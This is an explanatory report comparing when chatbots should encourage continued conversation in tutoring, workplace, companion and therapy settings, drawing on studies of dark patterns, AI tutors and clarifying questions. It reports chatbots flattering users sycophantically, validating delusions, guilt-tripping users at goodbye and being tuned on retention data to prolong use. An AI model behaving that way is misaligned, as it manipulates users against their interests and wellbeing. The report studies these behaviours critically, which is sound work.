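# When chatbots should encourage engagement: education and work compared with companionship and mental health

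## What engagement behaviour is and why context might matter

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a statistical system that generates text by predicting likely next words. Companies offer chatbots as tutors, office assistants, friends, romantic partners and therapists. Around half of American adults use one, and a quarter do so almost daily, according to a Pew survey cited in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a Virginia legislative commission on technology.

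Besides answering, many chatbots ask a question back, offer a next task, praise the user or bring up something from last week's conversation. *Engagement behaviour* is anything in a chatbot's output that makes a user more likely to continue the conversation or come back, whether or not this helps the user. An *engagement hook* is an engagement behaviour that prolongs use beyond what the user asked for or needs. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot conduct, makes a similar distinction. Wording alone is rarely enough to identify a hook, because the definition depends on what the user asked for and needs. The dispute is over how far knowing a chatbot's purpose can substitute for knowing those things about the user.

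### Three measures of engagement

People who write about engagement usually mean how long someone uses a chatbot (in minutes or messages), how often they return, or how much mental effort they put into a task. Companies can measure time and return visits from their logs, but effort, which teachers care about most, is harder to observe. A student who pastes in ten equations and copies out the solutions has sent plenty of messages but done almost no algebra. A programmer who gets a working fix in one reply has what she needed, even though she barely engaged with the chatbot.

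*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) notes, citing earlier research on interface design, that many systems treat time or activity as a sign of success. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites work in which targeted follow-up questions increased engagement and personal disclosure, but adds that a longer conversation is not necessarily better. Health researchers use the term *effective engagement* for the amount and kind of use that produces the intended benefit, rather than the most use.

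A company that looks only at total hours of use can also miss opposite patterns among its users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Heavier use overall went with higher well-being, but users who named companionship as their main reason reported lower well-being, and this association was stronger among those who used the app more intensively. The survey can't establish whether companionship use lowers well-being or unhappy people seek companions. Users with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main use.

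### The main engagement behaviours

| Behaviour | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Follow-up question | "How big is the room?" |
| Closing offer | "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" |
| Praise | "That's a really sharp question." |
| Memory of personal details | "How did your sister's exam go?" |
| Simulated emotion | "I was so happy to see your name." |
| Unprompted message | "No walk since Tuesday. Fancy one today?" |
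| Resistance to a goodbye | "Leaving already? I had something to show you." |

Some of these behaviours can turn into more troubling ones. Praise can become *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A closing offer becomes a teaser when the chatbot holds back something that would have fitted in the reply. Simulated emotion can go as far as a chatbot mentioning "the love that we shared", which *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes as an example of a cue that encourages people to keep chatting. Warmth, self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest often occur together. Researchers call this combination *relationship-seeking behaviour*, which means acting as if building a personal bond.

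The same behaviours appear in products with a clearly useful aim. *Bloom* (2025) describes an app for changing health habits, built around a chatbot with a bee avatar. Participants said that features such as optional unprompted messages and references to earlier chats made the bee feel present, and the researchers saw benefits for motivation and accountability. The researchers still advise using such cues with care, partly because a playful background display with no conversation also helped motivate people.

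### A taxonomy of dark patterns

The fullest catalogue of what can go wrong comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington that works on digital rights. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, list 37 *dark patterns*, a designers' term for deceptive or manipulative design that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. They collected patterns that earlier researchers had named in websites, games and social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. They sort the results into five areas:

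- exploitation of data and memory
- misleading information
- loss of autonomy for the sake of engagement
- false social and emotional connection
- pressure to spend money

Most of the behaviours in the table above fall under autonomy or false connection. Joshi and her co-authors compare follow-up questions and suggested next steps to the "infinite scroll" of a social media feed. They call output "playacting" when the chatbot seems to have memories, feelings or experiences, such as opinions about a film it "watched". Making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye falls under "agents playing on emotions".

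The catalogue lists possible patterns without measuring how common or harmful each one is. For some entries, such as showing advertisements to users at vulnerable moments, Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that any company does it. A few of the labels also look harsh. When someone asked about furniture for a feng shui room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget. Joshi and colleagues classify this as "privacy Zuckering", a pattern (named after Facebook's founder) in which a service prompts people to share more than they intended, though it is hard to advise on furniture without knowing the size of the room. They accept that such questions can be helpful, and see the danger in persistent requests from a company that profits from data and long conversations. Their classification therefore already depends on more than the wording of the question.

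They treat some patterns as wrong on their own: no product should play on users' emotions, target them when they are vulnerable or sneak purchases past them. Other patterns, they write, may be welcome to users but become harmful in combination, for instance when a user seeks an attachment and the company uses it to sell upgrades.

### How chatbots come to behave this way

The simplest cause of engagement behaviour is an instruction in the system prompt, a set of standing directions that the model receives along with the user's messages. The *deployer*, the business that builds a product on an AI model, writes this prompt. The instruction "End every reply with a question" is enough to produce follow-up questions in nearly every conversation. Instructions can also reduce such behaviour. When an update made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt within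 days to reduce the damage while it prepared to restore the older model.

That update also illustrates a second cause, training on people's ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

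A rating of this kind covers one reply, so it misses an evening wasted over many replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI documented this problem only for flattery and validation, but short-term feedback probably favours closing offers too, since a single offer looks helpful and is no burden to the reader.

Companies can also use retention data, meaning records of who keeps chatting or comes back. They can train on it directly, as the companion app Chai has done, or use it to choose between finished models. OpenAI describes the second approach, in which it gives a candidate model to a small share of users before a release and compares ratings and usage patterns. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times investigation, users were more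 likely to return daily to a version known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising the same investigation, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of the product's success.

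These routes can produce a hook even if nobody at the company intends one. Joshi and colleagues make this point too, though they observe that platforms show different patterns, which suggests that design choices matter. It is also hard to fit a chatbot's behaviour to its context, because a thumbs-up or a return visit looks much the same in the data whether the user came for help with algebra or because she was lonely. Unless the developer separates those cases, training pushes the model to behave the same way in all of them.

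### One sentence from four chatbots

Suppose a chatbot ends its reply with "Shall we try another one?"

Suppose an algebra tutor asks the question after a student reaches her first correct solution with two hints. This is good teaching, because a second equation without hints would show whether she can solve one alone. It is bad teaching if she has already solved eight in a row and has an essay due, or if the tutor will solve the next one for her.

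A coding assistant repairs one of five failing tests and offers to fix the other four. If the programmer wants all five fixed, the offer saves her from typing the request. But if she had asked for only one repair, the same offer would invite her into work she hadn't planned, with more code to check afterwards.

With a companion chatbot, "another one" might be another round of a word game. The user wants to pass the time pleasantly, so a longer conversation can be what he came for. But if he has just written that he must sleep, or has started turning down friends to stay in the chat, offering another round works against his interests.

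A therapy chatbot might suggest another breathing exercise. Many treatments rely on repeated practice, and a patient who stops after one attempt may get little from it. But someone whose distress rises with each exercise may need a pause or a human clinician. Some anxious patients also repeat exercises for reassurance, and for them another round can make the problem worse.

What counts as a benefit depends on the chatbot's purpose: skill in education, finished work in the workplace, enjoyment in companionship, and recovery in mental health. But knowing the purpose isn't enough to judge whether a particular user would gain from continuing at a given moment, so any of the four chatbots can be right or wrong to encourage it.

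### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that a chatbot's intended use should determine how it behaves, because the same behaviour has different effects in different contexts. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument for this claim. It argues that human relationships differ in how far they serve care, transaction, hierarchy and mating, and that each type has its own norms. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round. As chatbots take on similar roles, people apply some of the same norms to them.

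Earp and colleagues give an example of too little engagement. A user writes that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to, and the chatbot declines to discuss his personal life and points him to other resources. This looks like a fault in a wellness app's mental health screener, but may look like a sensible boundary in a maths tutor or a sales agent. The example is persuasive about what people will find appropriate, but it doesn't show what happens to the user afterwards, and a reply that suits the chatbot's role can still do harm. Earp and colleagues also point out that relationships with chatbots are "layered", because a company stands behind the tutor or friend and shapes the exchange. Norms borrowed from human friendship don't cover a friend whose owner tracks how often the user returns.

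One rival view holds that hooks are wrong everywhere, and that lawmakers and designers should restrict particular features in every product, whatever its label. The first claim is close to true by definition, since a hook already exceeds what the user asked for or needs, so the substantive claim is the second. JCOTS comes close to this second claim. It argues that the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features, and that a separate policy category for "AI companions" is not meaningful. It cites a British survey of teenagers who use AI companions, in which the favourite "companion" was ChatGPT.

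Yet JCOTS also gives context some weight. The commission describes follow-up questions as useful for learning how to use a model but risky when they draw people into very long conversations, and it calls "context and incentives" important factors. It also reports a study of adolescent mental health emergencies in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time. The study measured crisis responses, not engagement hooks, but it suggests that a product's category gives some indication of its risk.

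A blanket restriction on questions would also have drawbacks. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel, in which 1,035 American adults discussed politics with a chatbot that challenged their views. Participants became less extreme and less hostile to opponents after talking with a version that hedged its disagreement, paraphrased them and asked questions. Because this version combined questions with a softer tone, the effect can't be attributed to the questions alone. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that encouraging people to say more is suspect in itself.

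The other rival view is that adults should decide for themselves. Someone who knows that a companion is software and enjoys its simulated affection may reasonably ask why a designer should remove it. Joshi and colleagues partly agree. They recommend easy opt-outs, reversible settings and adjustable social styles, possibly with an unemotional default. But they also argue that knowing a chatbot is a machine does not remove its emotional pull. A choice made on the first day may not account for what develops later, such as *emotional dependence*, which means distress at being without the chatbot or a felt need for it.

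It is also unclear which choices should count. *Designed to Agree* cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries in which 77% wanted AI to do better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release seemed to like it. These were different people answering different questions, but a company that infers preferences only from clicks may build something its users would not endorse if asked.

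### What a product is for and what people do with it

"Context" has two meanings here, and the claim depends on which one is meant. The *deployment context* is the purpose for which a company offers a chatbot, such as tutoring, office work, companionship or treatment. The *context of use* is what a person is doing with it at a given moment.

A chatbot's stated purpose often differs from how people use it. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 users of ChatGPT and Replika, which its maker markets as a companion, and interviewed 30. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. The researchers recruited only people who spent more than three hours a week with one of the two, so the study offers little evidence about casual users. On Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues found that 11.8% of users chose companionship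 as their main purpose, while 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of that language belongs to role-play, which may explain part of the gap.

The way people use a chatbot can also change over time. JCOTS cites a six-month interview study that found "relational drift", in which conversations that began with a task became intimate. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before.

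If the rules for engagement behaviour depend on the deployment context, a developer can set them once, before release, and an auditor can check them. But a Replika user with a cover letter to edit then gets a companion's manner, and a grieving ChatGPT user gets an office assistant's. If the rules depend on the context of use, the chatbot has to infer from the conversation what the person is doing and detect when that changes. A wrong guess could mean responding coldly to someone who needs support, or simulating intimacy with someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

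## AI tutors: engagement that makes the student do the work

Education offers the strongest case for a chatbot that keeps asking questions. Students tend to remember what they have had to recall or explain, and questions make them do this. Psychologists call this kind of struggle a *desirable difficulty*. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review of research on AI in schools, describes desirable difficulties as challenges that improve long-term retention even though they feel less effective and lower performance during practice. This is a problem for a company that trains its model on thumbs-up clicks, because students may prefer the help that teaches them least while they are practicing.

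A tutor also can't help students who won't use it. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students often didn't want to use earlier educational software and computerised tutors. Chatbots may have the same problem. In *Investigating the impact of chatbot design features on affective variables*, a study of Korean students practising English, Lee, Lee and Kim (2026) found in a pilot that students might not talk to a chatbot for long without set tasks, so they gave each participant five tasks.

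Students who use an AI tutor more sometimes get better results, though the reason is often unclear. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* reports that pharmacy students who used an AI tutor seven or more times scored higher on average than those who used it once or twice. But the students chose how much to use it, and the most motivated probably study more with or without a chatbot. The difference between users and non-users was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

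### How a tutoring mode works

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a setting in ChatGPT that students can switch on or off during a conversation. It runs on system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and learning scientists, and OpenAI said it would later train the behaviour into its main models. Anthropic had released a similar Learning Mode for its chatbot Claude a few months earlier, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer* notes.

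A study mode session starts with questions about the student. If a student asks about feedback loops in biology, the first questions might be what grade she is in, whether she has studied the topic before and what she wants to achieve (Education Week, 2025). The session then alternates between questions, hints and short explanations, with quizzes to check what she has understood.

Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for help with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The tutor asks what she would do first. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and gets x = 9. An ordinary chatbot would probably correct the mistake and print the full solution. The tutor instead asks her to put 9 back into the original equation, where the left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23. She now knows that something is wrong but not where, so the tutor gives her a hint by asking which terms inside the bracket the 3 multiplies. She changes the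 left side to 3x − 12 and gets x = 17. When she checks this answer, both sides equal 39. The tutor then sets 5(x + 2) = 3x − 4, and she finds x = −7 without any hints.

The chatbot would look very engaging in the company's logs, because it took half a dozen replies to handle a request that needed one. But each question left some of the algebra for the student to do. Once she has solved the final equation without hints, and perhaps one more to rule out luck, the tutor has little reason to continue the conversation.

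OpenAI's announcement describes several ways to continue a session but no rule for ending one. It quotes one early user, a student who finally understood a difficult topic after "a 3-hour working session". The topic may have needed three hours, but the length of the session doesn't show whether it did.

### What happens when the chatbot gives the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when students can skip the work. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths with different kinds of help in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third group had no technology and used traditional resources such as the textbook,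 according to Knowledge at Wharton.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had a chatbot. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. PsyPost reports that the vast majority of GPT Base users just asked for the answer. The model's answers were right only 51% of the time, and students copied the wrong ones too.

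This trial is good evidence against giving students finished answers during practice. It is weaker evidence for a tutor that asks questions, because students who used GPT Tutor did much better during practice but no better on the exam than students with a textbook. GPT Tutor also had teachers' guidance that GPT Base lacked, so the hints may not explain the whole difference between the two.

OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school algebra, so students would copy fewer wrong answers, but reliable answers also make copying more tempting. A later study of American students suggests that the problem isn't limited to one model. The November 2026 update of the Stanford review, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, summarises the study, in which Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with the maths platform ALEKS. They compared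 text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of solving text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. The researchers couldn't see who had used a chatbot, but the pattern is what we would expect if many students had.

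### Tutors that improved learning

The best-known positive result comes from a physics course at Harvard in autumn 2023. Gregory Kestin and his colleagues randomly assigned fewer than 200 students either to attend class or to study the same topic in their dorms with an AI tutor built on ChatGPT. The groups swapped the following week, so each student learned one topic in class and another with the tutor. Short tests before and after each session measured what they had learned. KQED reports that students learned more than twice as much in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated.

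Students in Kestin's classes solved problems together before he explained anything, so the study compared the tutor with active learning rather than a dull lecture. The Center for Engaged Learning recommends the version published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 and values the study as an attempt to isolate the effect of how a lesson is delivered.

Kestin and his colleagues told the tutor to reveal one step of a solution at a time and to encourage students to try each step first. They gave it the correct solutions so that it wouldn't invent its own, and told it to keep its messages to a few sentences because ChatGPT tended to be "long-winded". The trial compared the tutor with a class, not with a wordier tutor or one that gave answers straight away, so it can't show which of these instructions mattered. Like the Turkish trial, it used a model that is now out of date.

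In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI reports randomly assigning more than 300 college students to prepare for two exams with either its study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The analysis counted everyone offered study mode, including those who barely used it during the nominal 40 minutes, so the results reflect how much students used it as well as how well it taught them. Technical problems also cut into study time before the neuroscience exam. Nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the microeconomics gain could come from having any chatbot.

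OpenAI concluded that exam scores miss much of what matters, and it is developing its own measures. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly cynical about a company creating new measures for its own product. The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI is right that one exam can't show whether learning lasts.

Walker and colleagues summarise newer trials, including some with good results in schools. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with students working in pairs. The trial covered 1,423 students, and maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who were already strong in maths gained more. In Taiwan, a trial with 90 tenth-graders tested study mode's questions and feedback during inquiry exercises. Students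 who used study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than classmates who received peer feedback or no extra help.

At Harvard, the researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom, and in Sierra Leone, the teachers ran the lessons. Because people kept the students working in both trials, neither shows that an AI tutor could hold students' attention at home by asking more questions or sending reminders.

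The wider evidence is mixed. Walker and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could credibly show cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when it produces the work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week report on the review, that almost every promising use came with caveats. Many of the 52 papers have not yet been peer reviewed, but they are a better guide than the more positive summaries. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses on AI in education, which pool the results of many studies. All 39 reported positive results, and the auditors found serious flaws in them.

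### Longer conversations or more effort?

If questions help because they make students think, a good tutor should make students work harder, but not necessarily longer. Several trials recorded time or effort as well as learning, which allows a rough test. The figures below come from Walker and colleagues, except for the Harvard results.

| Trial | Comparison | Time or effort | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
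| Kestin and colleagues, Harvard | AI tutor instead of class | Less time | More than twice as much |
| Barcaui, Brazil | ChatGPT instead of ordinary study resources | 3.2 hours instead of 5.8 | Lower score on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, US | AI tutor added to online maths practice | Slower practice, fewer questions completed | No overall gain on a later test |
| Cao and colleagues, US | Encouragement and hints before the answer, instead of the answer at once | More mental effort, more repeat attempts | Lower test score |
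| Chung and colleagues, Taiwan | Practice problems in an adapted order instead of a fixed one | Greater engagement | Higher score on an unaided exam |

The time students spend is a poor guide to whether they do the work themselves. Chatbots saved time at both Harvard and the Brazilian university, but the Harvard tutor made students attempt each step, while the Brazilian students used ChatGPT without guidance and could let it do much of the preparation for a presentation.

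The most sobering trial, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, covered 6,997 students aged roughly 11 to 14 in 20 American schools. The AI tutor gave hints and explanations, which took time away from practice. The researchers also varied whether students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. With that rule, the tutor improved results on one type of question that students had practised, but not on the broader test. Perhaps students read a hint more carefully when they can't advance without understanding it. The rule also gives each session a natural end, whereas a chatbot that always offers another problem does not.

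Feedback that makes students work harder does not always improve their test scores. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on exercises about multimedia design. Some students immediately got the correct answer and an explanation. Others first got encouragement, then prompts and hints, and then the answer. The second group felt more encouraged and more independent, worked harder and made more attempts, but scored lower on the test afterwards.

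One explanation is that some effort is wasted. Fesler and colleagues draw on cognitive load theory, which separates the productive mental work of learning from work that gets in the way. In the algebra example, finding out why 9 fails is productive, but guessing what a vague hint refers to would not be. Perhaps the students who struggled would also have caught up later. Desirable difficulties are supposed to pay off in the long run, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether gains from AI tools last that long.

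A smaller trial came closer to testing engagement behaviour directly. Rai and colleagues gave 90 programming students at an American university the same tutor, which offered hints in the form of questions. The tutor stepped in unprompted for some students and waited for others to ask. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the students improved. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit, but the result doesn't support the idea that a tutor should start more conversations.

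The Taiwanese trial is the best evidence that keeping students engaged can help them learn. Chung and colleagues taught Python to 770 high school students for five months, all with the same GPT-4o tutor, and varied only how the software ordered the practice problems. Students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher when the software based the order on their own learning behaviour, and beginners gained most. Greater engagement probably explains the gain, since the number and difficulty of the problems didn't seem to. Choosing the next problem well may therefore do more to keep students working than ending a reply with another question.

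### Warmth, praise and coming back

Warmth might help students persist even if it teaches them nothing directly. Lee and colleagues had 22 university students in Seoul practise English with three chatbots. One was supportive and caring and occasionally corrected mistakes, another was equally warm but commented on the student's English in every reply, and the third was distant and impersonal. Students most enjoyed the warm chatbot that made occasional corrections. They enjoyed the distant one least and found it more boring than the other two. Their anxiety and curiosity didn't differ significantly between chatbots.

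This wasn't a fair test of engaging personalities, because students found the distant chatbot rude and aggressive, and one got angry and broke off the conversation. Each chatbot also discussed a different topic (insomnia, dieting or phone addiction). The study suggests that rudeness drives students away, but it doesn't show that a caring manner works better than plain politeness. Lee and colleagues didn't measure learning either, so the second chatbot's constant feedback might have improved students' grammar even though it made the chatbot less enjoyable.

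*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Students were more likely to keep using ChatGPT if they used it for structured tasks such as writing code, applying a theory or answering multiple-choice questions. They were more likely to stop if they often had to reword requests or clarify what they meant. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would return the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. Ammari and colleagues think students find it rewarding when a chatbot admits a mistake and corrects it.

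That may be so, but students who complain about a bad answer may already be the more committed ones. The logs also come from a period when ChatGPT made more mistakes. A student who uses ChatGPT to answer multiple-choice questions for her every week is also a loyal user. A company that trained its tutor to increase return visits might end up with one that apologises to students even when the students are wrong.

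Two large trials in Walker and colleagues' review show a similar gap between taking part and learning. Ozturk and colleagues sent personalised messages with feedback, encouragement and study advice to students in an online economics course in Turkey with 28,833 participants. The messages slightly raised midterm scores and got more students to sit the final exam, but didn't significantly raise final exam scores. Lim and colleagues gave teachers AI summaries of their students' work. The students started and finished more assignments, but their scores didn't significantly improve. Getting more students to sit the final exam is still worthwhile, especially in an online course, where it is easy to drift away.

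Praise can do more harm than wasting a minute of a student's time, because students use it to judge their own work. If the algebra tutor had greeted 3x − 4 with "Great start!", the student would have had good reason to think she had expanded the bracket correctly. Sycophancy is especially harmful in a tutor because a beginner often can't tell flattery from feedback. One of Lee and colleagues' students said that, because the warm chatbot was kind, she was less nervous and "could more easily overlook my mistakes". That is probably progress for someone afraid to speak English at all, but she could lose marks for those mistakes in a grammar exam. Praise for something specific and true, such as checking both sides of the equation, encourages the student without hiding the error.

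Students won't reliably notice the problem themselves. In a trial also included in the Stanford review, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study texts by using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both. Students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used it without taking notes understood and remembered the least.

### Students who only want the answer

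Many students feel that a tutor's questions get in their way. Blasco and Charisi tested chatbots with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain. A chatbot that led students through questions increased their engagement, but they rated it less helpful than one that answered directly. Hamsa Bastani told Fesler and colleagues that students "keep bypassing heuristic guardrails", meaning the rules meant to stop a tutor from giving solutions.

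Some of this resistance is a wish to avoid homework, and a good tutor should not give in to it. But students are sometimes right to object. A student working on a mechanics problem may need a calculus rule that she learned last year and can't recall. Another may have solved the equation and want to check her answer before class. A complete beginner may learn more from a worked example than from questions she can't answer. Fesler and colleagues describe this last case as part of the *expertise reversal effect*, in which worked examples tend to help novices, while more advanced students benefit from solving problems alone.

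Trials of withholding help have had mixed results. When Fischer and colleagues gave 334 German university students a chatbot for studying economics, those who could use it from the start did better than those who had to wait ten minutes. In Spain, Rotter and colleagues found that students did better on reading tasks when software decided whether and when to give them a chatbot than when they had it throughout, but not significantly better than students with no chatbot.

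Students can also learn from a chatbot without a special tutoring mode. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, using either general AI tools or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic both immediately afterward and a week later. Within that group, gains lasted better among students who had mainly asked for explanations than among those who had mainly had the AI draft their essays. This suggests that how students use AI tools may affect how well they retain what they learn, though the students chose their own approach, so the difference could have other causes.

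Students can switch study mode off when they only need a fact, but they can also switch it off when a little more struggle would teach them something. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 OpenAI has automatically placed users it identifies as under 18 in a version of ChatGPT meant to help them learn and think critically. *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced flashcards and quizzes for it in October. Age is only a rough guide to what a user needs, since a sixteen-year-old may just want a bus timetable and an adult may be relearning algebra for a job application.

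Asking about goals at the start of a study session is a quick way to narrow the gap, much as a clarifying question at work can prevent a wasted draft. A student who wants to check one answer before class can do so in a single reply, while one who has to pass an exam alone next week needs the hints and then a few problems without them.

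## Work and research assistants: clarifying questions and offers to continue

A tutor's extra questions can count as practice, since a student needs to do the algebra herself. But a manager who asks for a sales summary usually just wants the summary. Extra exchanges at work take time, so they are justified only if they improve the result or reduce later work.

Three behaviours often lengthen a work conversation. Suppose the manager asks an assistant to summarise last quarter's sales for a meeting. The assistant might first ask a *clarifying question*, such as whether the summary is for the board or the sales team. While she edits the draft, it might make an *unprompted suggestion* that she check two regional totals that don't match. Once the summary is finished, it might add a *closing offer* to turn it into slides.

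| Behaviour | What it costs | What it may save |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Time to read and reply, and a wait for the answer | A draft based on a wrong guess |
| Unprompted suggestion | A break in concentration | A mistake she would have found late or never |
| Closing offer | A few seconds of reading, and sometimes work nobody needed | Thinking of the next request and typing it |

### When a clarifying question pays for itself

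Suppose the manager needs 20 seconds to answer the question and would need 10 minutes to redo a summary written for the wrong audience. The question saves her time on average if it has more than about a 3% chance (20 ÷ 600 seconds) of preventing a redo. A question about the audience probably meets that threshold, but a question about the font probably doesn't.

The threshold depends heavily on how much time a redo would take. If the manager can get a new version and skim it in 30 seconds, asking is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds two thirds, so the assistant should usually just guess. If the assistant is about to work alone for an hour, and a wrong guess would waste all of it, asking is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 0.6%. But the assistant has to ask before the manager leaves, because a question that appears once she is in a meeting can hold up the work until she gets back.

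An assistant can also state its assumption ("I've written this for the board") and carry on. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a similar feature in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start so users can correct it while it works. OpenAI described the model as needing "less back and forth".

### Details that users leave out

Clarifying questions are most valuable when people don't know which details matter. Patients, for example, often don't know what a doctor would ask. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which chatbots assessed medical scenarios accurately when given the full description. When ordinary people acted out the same scenarios with the same chatbots, performance fell by more than half, largely because people struggled to supply necessary context.

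Sayres and colleagues at Google built a "Wayfinding AI" by training a Gemini model to ask about people's circumstances. They tested successive versions in four studies with 163 people, who brought their own health questions. The first study compared a version that answered immediately with one that asked questions for four turns first, and eight of ten participants preferred the one that asked questions. In the second, the chatbot gave long answers with questions scattered through them, and only one participant in ten answered any. One person took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers therefore moved the answer into a separate column and left the questions in the main conversation.

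In the final study, 130 Americans tried both the Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini model, without knowing which was which. They found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time.

Conversations with the Wayfinding AI were longer, averaging 4.51 turns compared with 3.69. The whole increase came from people trying to find out what was causing their symptoms, and their conversations averaged 4.96 turns compared with 3.29. Conversations on other health topics were shorter, though that difference could be due to chance. The deployment context was the same for everyone, so a rule based on the product's purpose would have treated these users alike.

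The new layout may explain part of the preference, since the ordinary model didn't have it. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone made better health decisions. Telling a model to ask questions isn't enough to make it ask good ones. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions.

### Less checking after a question

A good clarifying question can also make people less careful with the assistant's answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people each use an AI assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York or finding a flat. The assistant asked half of the participants two clarifying questions before each answer and answered the other half straight away.

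Every decision came with three firm requirements. Each person received three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, the person buying the smart lock needed it installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether he wanted to install it himself, then recommend a lock that suited his choice but took two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
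|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |

Some of the time saved was a real benefit, because people who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood and asked less often for changes to suit their preferences. But they also felt less need to double-check and accepted more flawed answers. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a company that surveyed its users about trust could miss the problem.

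Participants accepted 60% of answers with an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed an issue and see their preference in the answer, they treat the issue as settled. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question from that of the more personal answer. The decisions about the lock and the flat also had no real consequences for participants, and people might check more carefully at work.

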